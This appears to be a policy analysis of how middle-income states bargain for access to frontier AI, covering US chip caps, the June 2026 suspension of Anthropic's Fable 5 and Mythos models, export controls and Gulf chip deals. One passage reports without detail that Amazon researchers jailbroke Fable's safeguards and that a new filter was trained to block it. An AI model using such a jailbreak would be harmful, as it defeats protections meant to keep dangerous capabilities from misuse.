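Suppose a tax office has a million documents to check each year and a budget of $1 million, and using the best model costs $5 a document. The office can check 200,000 now and needs a fivefold price cut to check them all. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that takes about seven and a half months. If a treaty slowed the decline to twofold a year, it would take 28 months. The slowdown would therefore add about 20 months of incomplete checks. The lost value would be smaller than the number of unchecked documents suggests, because the office would start with those most likely to reveal fraud. In the condition for accepting a limit, this loss is part of M, the value of the later models and price cuts given up.

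Test scores probably make the decline look steeper than it is for such an office. Developers train small models to score highly on well-known tests, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on science questions may be much worse at Portuguese tax law or spoken Hausa. Waiting also does not help a buyer who always needs the newest model, such as a bank whose attackers have it.

A government may also want to run the model itself, so that no foreign company can switch it off. How long it must wait to do so depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which Mozilla put at about 4.4 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. A ministry waits for the open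 version and for lower prices at the same time, so the two delays overlap. If it is waiting for a tenfold price cut, the open-weight lag hardly lengthens the wait.

A freeze at the frontier would not take away today's best performance, but it would weaken three pressures that lower its price. Developers make much of AI cheaper by distilling large models into small ones, and better large models can produce better training data for the small ones. New releases also push down the price of older models, whose customers would otherwise switch. And companies invest in chips and more efficient software partly because they expect to sell stronger models later.

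For a while, compute freed from research and training would have the opposite effect. If a treaty led OpenAI to switch the half of its compute that it had used for this work to serving customers, it could answer roughly twice as many requests with the same chips. Prices might fall quickly in the first year of a pause, then more slowly once companies had cut their orders for new chips.

The terms of the limit would determine how much the price decline slowed. With a cap at 10^26 operations, the price of today's performance might keep falling severalfold a year. Under MIRI's stricter draft, most further savings would have to come from more efficient software for existing models. If those software gains halved the price each year, a hundredfold fall would take more than six and a half years, longer than the five-year term that Finke recommends for a treaty.

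## When the United States restricted access to chips and models

American companies design nearly all the world's AI chips and own most of the data centres that use them, so the US government can influence how much AI almost any country gets. Since January 2025 it has issued a cap on the number of chips each country could buy, an order that cut foreigners off from two models, and a licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies. It withdrew the cap before companies had to comply and lifted the order within three weeks. The licence rule has been in force since November 2026.

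### A chip cap for most of the world

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed every country in one of three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners faced no restrictions, while more than 120 other countries faced new ones, according to PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*. All eighteen were rich. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under older, stricter controls. The second tier included the remaining middle-income states, such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, along with many rich states. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes the tier as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, points out that Singapore had the same status as Yemen.

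The cap allowed each second-tier country to import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. That many chips could serve about 50 million people at OpenAI's ratio of one chip per thousand users, or repeat Grok 4's training run in nine or ten months. Kenya and Peru would have stayed far below the cap, and orders of up to 1,700 chips were exempt. The cap could have affected India, whose subsidised national pool alone had about 38,000 chips by early 2026.

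A government could double its chip cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House (2025). That let it buy another $1.6 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices. Companies could also buy chips beyond the country cap if they accepted American security requirements. MeriTalk reports that a vetted company based outside the allied states could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. These terms were the closest any government has come to offering AI access in return for restraint. But the restraint was mostly keeping chips away from China, and the United States accepted no limit on its own AI.

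Countries that hoped to host American data centres would have had to compete for them. Under the rule, American cloud companies could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company that put the full 7 percent in each of Malaysia, India and Brazil would have had only 4 percent left for more than a hundred others.

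The Trump administration withdrew the rule, including its cap on American chips, on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) first cited the burden on American companies, then the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". On the same day, the bureau issued guidance about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, which made the main alternative to American chips look riskier.

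Nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the offer of a doubled cap. The United States turned to separate deals, including some with the rich Gulf states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that this approach would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the US government had the staff to handle. A small country could do worse under this system than under a cap. Kenya's buyers would at least have known how many chips they could expect to import under a cap, whereas a country that needs its own deal must first get the attention of US officials.

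### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. It restricted the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The first organizations were American, but by early June about 200 institutions in 15 countries had access, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

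Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then to the Treasury secretary. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

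The US government's letter ordering Anthropic to block foreign access to its two top models arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models rather than on hardware.

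Lutnick cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be the jailbreak, which it considered minor. It later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives also told the government that no real risk justified the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. A US official said the government had run its own tests.

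Other disputes may have contributed. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable's release. According to the report, officials had learned that a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China had access to Mythos. SK Telecom, the firm named in some accounts, said there was no basis for linking it with China. If the report is right, access by an ally's company was one of US officials' original concerns.

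The order covered U.S. allies, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, as fully as it covered Brazil or China. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days.

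Most users lost little at first. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models remained available, and Fable had been public for only three days. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms had already built Fable into their work, but few can have depended on it so soon. Organizations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost more, because they had no equally good replacement while attackers kept working. In Keohane and Nye's terms, most countries were sensitive to the cut-off but not yet very vulnerable to it.

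### How other governments answered

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should diversify. He said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that it would be wrong not to learn from it (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He appealed to Trump to share the technology, warned that American AI companies could lose value if access could stop at any moment, and promised more money for French AI.

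The G7 group of rich democracies met in France from June 15 to 17, while the models were still offline. The governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

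India, Brazil and Kenya attended parts of the summit as guests. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that all democratic countries should have access to models that could protect their critical systems, and that the benefits of AI must reach the Global South, according to PMIndia (2026). India, Brazil and Kenya would qualify for access under his standard, but Vietnam probably would not. None of the three guests could count on a place in a scheme for close American allies. An opinion article in ThePrint says that India and France agreed to set up a joint working group on AI governance in response to the order.

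Many of the plans that politicians cited in June were older than the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the European Commission had presented its technology package on June 3, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years and no settled source for the money. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI. Earlier in the year, India had chosen 12 companies to build its own models, according to Outlook Business. The cut-off strengthened the case for these plans, but it cannot have caused them. Budgets and contracts that governments approved afterwards would be better evidence of its effect.

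### Why the order ended

Washington first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore access for foreign organizations that had used Mythos.

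The public accounts mostly describe a technical negotiation. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the National Security Agency and the government's AI testing centre rejected their first changes, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and the agency heads gradually approved. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Lutnick listed the company's commitments to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity in a letter described in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

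Allied pressure could have helped in two ways. The summit brought Trump together with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. Macron's warning about company values may also have mattered, since Anthropic was preparing to go public. According to the G7 Research Group, Macron said after the summit that he expected wider access within weeks, and he was right about Fable.

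This pressure seems to have mattered little. Britain got no exemption, the first organizations to regain Mythos were all American, and the reported conditions for lifting the controls concerned the company's conduct rather than any foreign government's. Protests from American executives and the cost to American firms are at least as likely to have hurried the decision. Rich allies with intelligence ties to Washington appear to have had little influence over when they regained access, and a middle-income state acting alone could expect to have less.

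In late June, OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request, so the episode is harder to dismiss as a quarrel with one company. Winter-Levy sees the two cases as the beginnings of a system in which Washington holds back the best models, and expects tighter restrictions if AI progress speeds up.

### What remote chips are worth to a Chinese developer

Chinese companies cannot freely import the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

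Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). In the worked example of the AI race, the challenger gained the most from an extra unit of compute when size brought a large advantage. Moonshot's forecast fits the idea that compute is worth a great deal to a challenger, since the same loss would cause no such delay in Peru, which has no frontier model. The forecast is weak evidence, though, because it concerns one company and a complete loss of access, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has reason to emphasise the harm. It also does not show how much Beijing values winning.

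Some of the harm would fall on middle-income states. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could lose a Chinese customer because of a rule that its government had no part in writing. Users of open models could also be worse off. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would on average be six months old rather than three. Other Chinese developers that rent chips abroad face the same rule, so switching from Kimi to another Chinese model might not avoid the delay. In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer with an open model worth 7 ended with 9.5. If slower releases cut the model's value to 5, the buyer would end with 8.5, even though nobody had restricted the buyer's access.

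### Access as a reward

A government that accepts limits on AI in return for access has to consider how long the access will last. Suppose access is worth 1 unit a year for five years, with a 10 percent chance each year that the supplier's government ends it for good. The offer is then worth about 3.7 units rather than 5, or about 2.7 if the annual risk is 20 percent. A state that would lose 3 units by accepting the limits should sign in the first case and refuse in the second.

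Most cut-offs might be as short as the one in June, which lasted about 1 percent of a five-year term. An interruption of that length would barely reduce the value of the offer to a school or tax office. But it could be disastrous for a bank during a cyberattack, which is perhaps when a supplier is most likely to restrict its models. A state would therefore want protection against long interruptions, and against any interruption to its cyber defences.

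A contract with Anthropic would not have protected the EU's access in June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic to regain access. A useful guarantee of access would therefore have to bind the US government.

Without a guarantee, states have more reason to look for substitutes, such as Chinese open models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes an industry source who expected foreign customers to be more reluctant to commit to American AI after the order. The United States could therefore lose influence over countries with a real choice of supplier. A country that needs the best model does not yet have that choice.

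### Access as a penalty

The June order also showed that a frontier state can withdraw a model from the whole world in less than five hours, without sending inspectors or intercepting a shipment. A coalition could use the same method to punish a state for breaking an AI treaty, at least against users of models that run on companies' own servers.

The order cut off Americans too, but more selective penalties are possible. When the US government let Mythos return on June 26, it listed the organizations that could use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off a single telecommunications company soon after the government asked. A penalty aimed at one country could use lists of approved customers, although some users would find ways around it.

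The law could also be an obstacle. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was "on very shaky legal ground", because the export laws it relied on were not written for models that people use over the internet. A treaty that depended on such penalties would need clearer legislation, and for American models, Congress would have to pass it.

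Withholding access is also expensive for the country that does it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026), and executives asked Washington to lift the June order within two days. Washington could therefore sustain a threat against one middle-income country more easily than against the whole EU.

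None of this shows that a state would accept a limit to keep its access. In June, Washington asked nothing of foreign governments, so they had nothing to comply with or refuse. The chip rule contained demands on them, but it never took effect.

The June order may even have made the threat less useful. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by complying. For a state deciding whether to accept a limit,

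incentive to comply = (chance of a cut-off after refusing − chance of a cut-off after complying) × value of access

If access is worth 10 and only states that refuse to comply lose it, the incentive to comply is 10. If a state that complies still has a 30 percent chance of losing access, the incentive falls to 7. Canada and Britain lost access in June without having broken any agreement, which gave other governments a reason to raise their estimate of the risk to states that comply. To make the penalty effective again, Washington would have to commit to rules about when it will cut countries off, and then not cut off states that follow them.

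## Supplier countries, data-centre hosts and allies: what they have obtained

Unlike in the June suspension, the US government has often wanted something that a state without frontier AI could give or refuse, such as an export ban, a site for data centres, investment or political support. Some of those states got chips, lower tariffs or exemptions from American rules in return. None is known to have demanded a limit on AI as a condition of cooperating.

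Published cases are better evidence of what governments wanted than of how much influence they had. Governments publicise their successes and tend to exaggerate them, while a threat that works in a private meeting leaves no public record. If a Dutch minister once talked American officials out of a chip rule by mentioning ASML, the public would see only that no rule was issued.

### The Netherlands and ASML

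The Dutch government decides where ASML may sell its machines, and it has used that power mainly to restrict China. In 2019, after American officials lobbied against the sale, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. In September 2023 the Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV), an older technology than extreme ultraviolet. A year later they extended the requirement to two earlier models. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists this alignment of export controls among the tools Washington had already been using to reorder the chip supply chain.

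The Dutch had strong reasons to accept US demands for controls on ASML's sales to China. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the US claims legal authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, so Washington could have tried to block many of the sales itself. The Netherlands also relies on American military protection. The Dutch government said the controls served its own security, and it may well have believed that, but it had allowed ASML to sell the same immersion machines to China until the US objected.

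In return, the Netherlands kept control of the licences. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. ASML could therefore keep applying to The Hague rather than Washington for most licences. The exemption has some value, but it is a small return given ASML's monopoly, and the Dutch received no public promise of access to AI models or chips.

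A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, threatens this arrangement. It would extend export controls to immersion DUV machines and to support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they refused, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, roughly a quarter of what ASML sold in 2025.

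The Dutch have used diplomacy to oppose the MATCH Act, a US bill that would restrict ASML's exports. By late June, ministers had travelled to Washington for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters reporting relayed by a Chinese state newspaper (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological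 advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions a threat to withhold machines from the chipmakers that supply America, and such a threat would be clumsy. ASML's largest customers include TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so an embargo would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first and cost ASML most of its income. Machines already in factories would keep printing chips for some time. A state that controls a chokepoint can influence how its allies use it against outsiders, but it has much less leverage over its most powerful ally.

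The Dutch government wants limits on AI, since it published the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, but there is no public sign that it has linked testing to ASML. An offer would probably work better than a threat. The Netherlands could agree to tighter export controls on China if Congress required American developers to test their models. The MATCH Act would weaken even that offer, because Washington would be taking the tighter controls without giving anything in return.

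### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, as Tran notes, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories there that need American equipment. After the 2022 US export controls threatened those factories, Seoul asked Washington for exceptions and obtained waivers that let both companies bring in equipment without a licence for each shipment. Tran argues that the waivers gave South Korea time and that Washington had to worry about pushing it towards Beijing.

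But the waivers depended on the discretion of American officials. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw them, and at the end of the year it replaced them with approvals for 2026 only. Yearly approvals let Washington ask for something new at each renewal. South Korea has done better as a buyer. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the government and four large companies. Nvidia needs Korean memory to make such chips, which may have given South Korea higher priority as a customer.

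Taiwan has more to withhold than any other supplier. In January 2026 it agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States cut its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Much of the money is for chip factories in America, which will make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

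Taiwan has been bolder with a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the plan two days later, after South Africa offered talks. So a middle-income state may face a chokepoint controlled by another state without frontier AI, with fewer means to retaliate than the United States has.

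Japan's experience suggests why suppliers rarely make such threats. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023, but by then some customers had found other suppliers.

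Japan now mostly tries to keep its options open. According to Chatham House, Japan uses American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House also warns that mixing suppliers, particularly in defence, may make all of them suspicious. No public report shows Taiwan, South Korea or Japan making its supplies conditional on a limit to AI.

### Chips for the Gulf

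The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had money, electricity and sites for data centres. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

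The UAE agreed to align its security rules with those of the United States and to finance data centres there at least as large as the ones it got at home. G42 had already sold its Chinese investments and begun to remove Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington. This fits Chatham House's warning that countries aligning with one bloc lose access to the other's technology and markets.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Humain had talked of several hundred thousand chips over five years. Saudi Arabia had just raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

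If one GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, each approval covered the equivalent of roughly 90,000 H100s. That was about a third of the share G42 had expected in a single year, but nearly twice what the withdrawn chip rule would have let the whole UAE import by 2027 under the basic national cap. So the two Gulf states gained from bargaining separately, though most middle-income states could not have offered as much in return.

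Neither state is known to have sought a limit on AI, and both have a commercial reason to avoid one. A cap on training would reduce demand for new data centres unless developers used the spare capacity to run models. But if the Gulf states hosted much of the world's compute, an agreement would need their cooperation, because inspectors would have to enter data centres on their territory. The chips that American companies own in Abu Dhabi would be easier to cover, because Washington could impose obligations on those companies directly.

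### What a data centre buys

Governments often treat data centres as valuable in themselves. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, argues that compute helps a country only if there is enough of it, of the right kind, for a definite purpose. He distinguishes four purposes that a government might have at home:

- running a few sensitive services, such as power grids or military systems;
- running all the AI that the country uses;
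- training specialised models;
- training frontier models.

The data centres and chips a country needs depend on which models it plans to run. To run American closed models at home, it needs data centres secure enough that the models' developers will not fear theft. If it plans to use open-weight models, it can spend less on security and may manage with older chips. In 2025 most of the middle-power projects that Leicht looked at aimed for between 100,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents within two years, but he found few signs that governments had decided what the projects were for.

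Leicht doubts that running all their AI at home is worth the cost for most countries. Domestic data centres give some protection against being cut off by foreign suppliers, but a country would still have to import new chips and models, and would often pay more for electricity. A middle-income government could get much of that protection by running AI for its hospitals, banks and tax system in a small, well-guarded domestic centre and buying the rest abroad.

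Leicht also considers whether a country could become an "AI oil state". Such a state could earn money by renting out chips, raise world prices by holding back supply, or sell capacity to countries that recognised the need for it late. In a severe crisis between the United States and China, it could even change sides and take the chips with it. Leicht projected that the UAE might have about two million H100 equivalents during 2026, and that its build-out could eventually give it 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute. By comparison, a major oil producer in the 2010s had around 5 percent of world oil output. He expected European and French projects combined to reach perhaps 2 percent of the world's compute in early 2027.

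Epoch AI estimates that there are 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so 5 percent would be a million. The approval G42 received in November covers less than a tenth of that million. American companies' chips in the UAE add to the country's total, but the UAE cannot rent them out or withhold them without seizing them. A host that seized chips would lose its supplier and soon need replacements.

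A host's lasting asset is its ability to get chips running quickly. Leicht thinks Western countries may end up with more chips than they can power, because of slow permits, weak grids and local opposition. A country with spare electricity and few planning obstacles would then have something to offer even if it owned no chips. He expects the UAE to be such a host and thinks Saudi Arabia might be. Middle-income hosts would also have to convince lenders and customers, which Lokshin's trade model suggests is harder than finding cheap power.

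### India and Malaysia

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, began in December 2025 without India (NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). India joined in February 2026, and in November it was one of ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further Pax Silica text on protecting AI supply chains. The others were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). India is the only middle-income signatory.

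Two weeks before it joined, India had agreed the outline of a trade deal with Washington. The United States would cut its tariff on Indian goods from as much as 50 percent to 18 percent, and the two countries would greatly increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre equipment. The outline gave no number of chips. Half of the 50 percent tariff was a penalty for buying Russian oil, so part of India's gain was relief from pressure that Washington had applied.

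Tran sees India's main influence in how governments talk about AI. As host of the G20 in 2023, India moved the discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations. This change may help poorer countries ask for access, but it requires very little of the frontier states and, if anything, shifts attention away from limits. India has mostly asked for a share of AI's benefits.

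Malaysia's data centres gave it more to protect than to trade. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US government had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling to China. Ten days later Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipment of American AI chips. The US government did not issue the draft rule that year. Malaysia may have averted it by acting first, or American officials may have dropped it for other reasons; public records don't show which.

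In its October 2025 Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, Malaysia undertook to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. It also promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States. The United States may end the agreement if Malaysia signs a new trade deal with a country that threatens essential American interests. In return, the United States kept its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted a long list of products, but it did not promise any quantity of AI chips.

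The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them, so much of the relief Malaysia had bargained for lost its value. Malaysia's experience fits Leicht's prediction that if the superpowers treated AI as a military asset, their partners would have to enforce export controls and guard their data centres to stay supplied. Malaysia has accepted the kind of duties that a chip-tracking treaty would impose, but these duties restrict China's AI without restricting American developers.

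### Minerals

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country, mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025, when prices were very low, and in October replaced the ban with annual quotas of less than half its 2024 output. The price more than doubled during 2025. So Congo can raise the world price, at least while buyers' stocks run down.

Congo wanted Washington's help against rebels supported by Rwanda. In December 2025 it signed a partnership that gave American investors preferential access to some of its mining projects, alongside an American-brokered peace agreement with Rwanda. Within days the rebels took another Congolese city. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries and alloys, and chips need very little of it, so at most a small part of Congo's leverage came from AI.

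Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to make foreign companies process the metal there. Chinese companies built most of the smelters, and Indonesia's exports of nickel products rose roughly tenfold in about five years. This is one of the clearest successes a middle-income state has had with a raw material, although it made the industry dependent on Chinese owners. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to lift restrictions on exports of industrial minerals to the United States, in a deal that cut a threatened tariff from 32 to 19 percent. Indonesian officials said that the ban on raw ore would stay.

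A mineral supplier has much more bargaining power when buyers have no alternative, as China has shown. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and some chipmaking equipment. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths and does not rely on American protection, and no middle-income state without frontier AI has both advantages.

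### What the two camps offer

American and Chinese schemes for attracting partners ask for little on paper, and none of them requires a limit on AI.

| Offer | Who takes part | What they undertake | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | Joint projects, possible investment |
| American AI Exports Program | Foreign buyers of approved packages | Compliance with US export controls | Chips, models and software, with help to finance them |
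| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, several later signatories | Cooperation on AI governance | A place in a body based in Shanghai |
| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone | Licence terms | Free models to run and adapt |

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls the group the best vehicle for American technological leadership but finds few tangible results so far. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the group's founding text as a declaration of intent that contains no new chip policies. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish whether any of that money had been appropriated or spent. At 2025 prices, $250 million would buy about 8,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what the American approval allowed G42 to import.

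Another project, worth up to $50 million, would check cargo electronically, starting in Panama. It could speed up customs for reliable shippers, and Bean points out that it could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. One of the group's few concrete benefits would therefore also let Washington monitor trade. A treaty that tracked chips could use the same system if China and the other parties trusted whoever ran it.

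Hosting a project can also be unpopular. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a middle-income member, protested against a planned industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A government facing such protests has to show voters a more visible benefit than a place in a supply-chain forum.

At a summit in Washington in June 2026, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They said they aimed to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and planned to expand access to compute. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The wording is loose enough to let a signatory support mandatory testing, but the US government could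 quote it against one that did. Membership did not visibly protect signatories from the model suspension then in force.

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, the Commerce Department selects groups of companies that offer chips, data services, models, security and applications as one package, and these groups get priority for government loans and guarantees. Such a package could be very useful to a country with little technical expertise, but it would also make it harder for that country to change one supplier at a time. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default".

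China's World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, is more open but vaguer. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among the founders and gives the aim as beneficial, safe and fair AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's summary does not mention any promise of chips or duty to restrain development.

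Beijing's most useful offer is its companies' open-weight models, but they are a poor reward for membership because anyone can download them without joining anything. They still serve China's interest by giving governments a reason to resist American terms. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the November declaration "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

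### Whether rivalry raises the price

In principle, an undecided state can make the two powers bid against each other. Suppose its cooperation is worth 10 to Washington and 6 to Beijing. Washington must then offer slightly more than 6 to secure it. If the cooperation is worth only 1 to Beijing, slightly more than 1 is enough. What the state obtains depends on how much the losing power would have offered, so it gains most when both powers value its cooperation highly.

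A superpower can also win a state's support with a smaller offer by threatening to punish it for siding with the rival. If Washington would impose tariffs that cost the state 4 for siding with Beijing, Beijing's offer of 6 is worth only 2. The clause on deals with hostile countries in Malaysia's agreement works this way.

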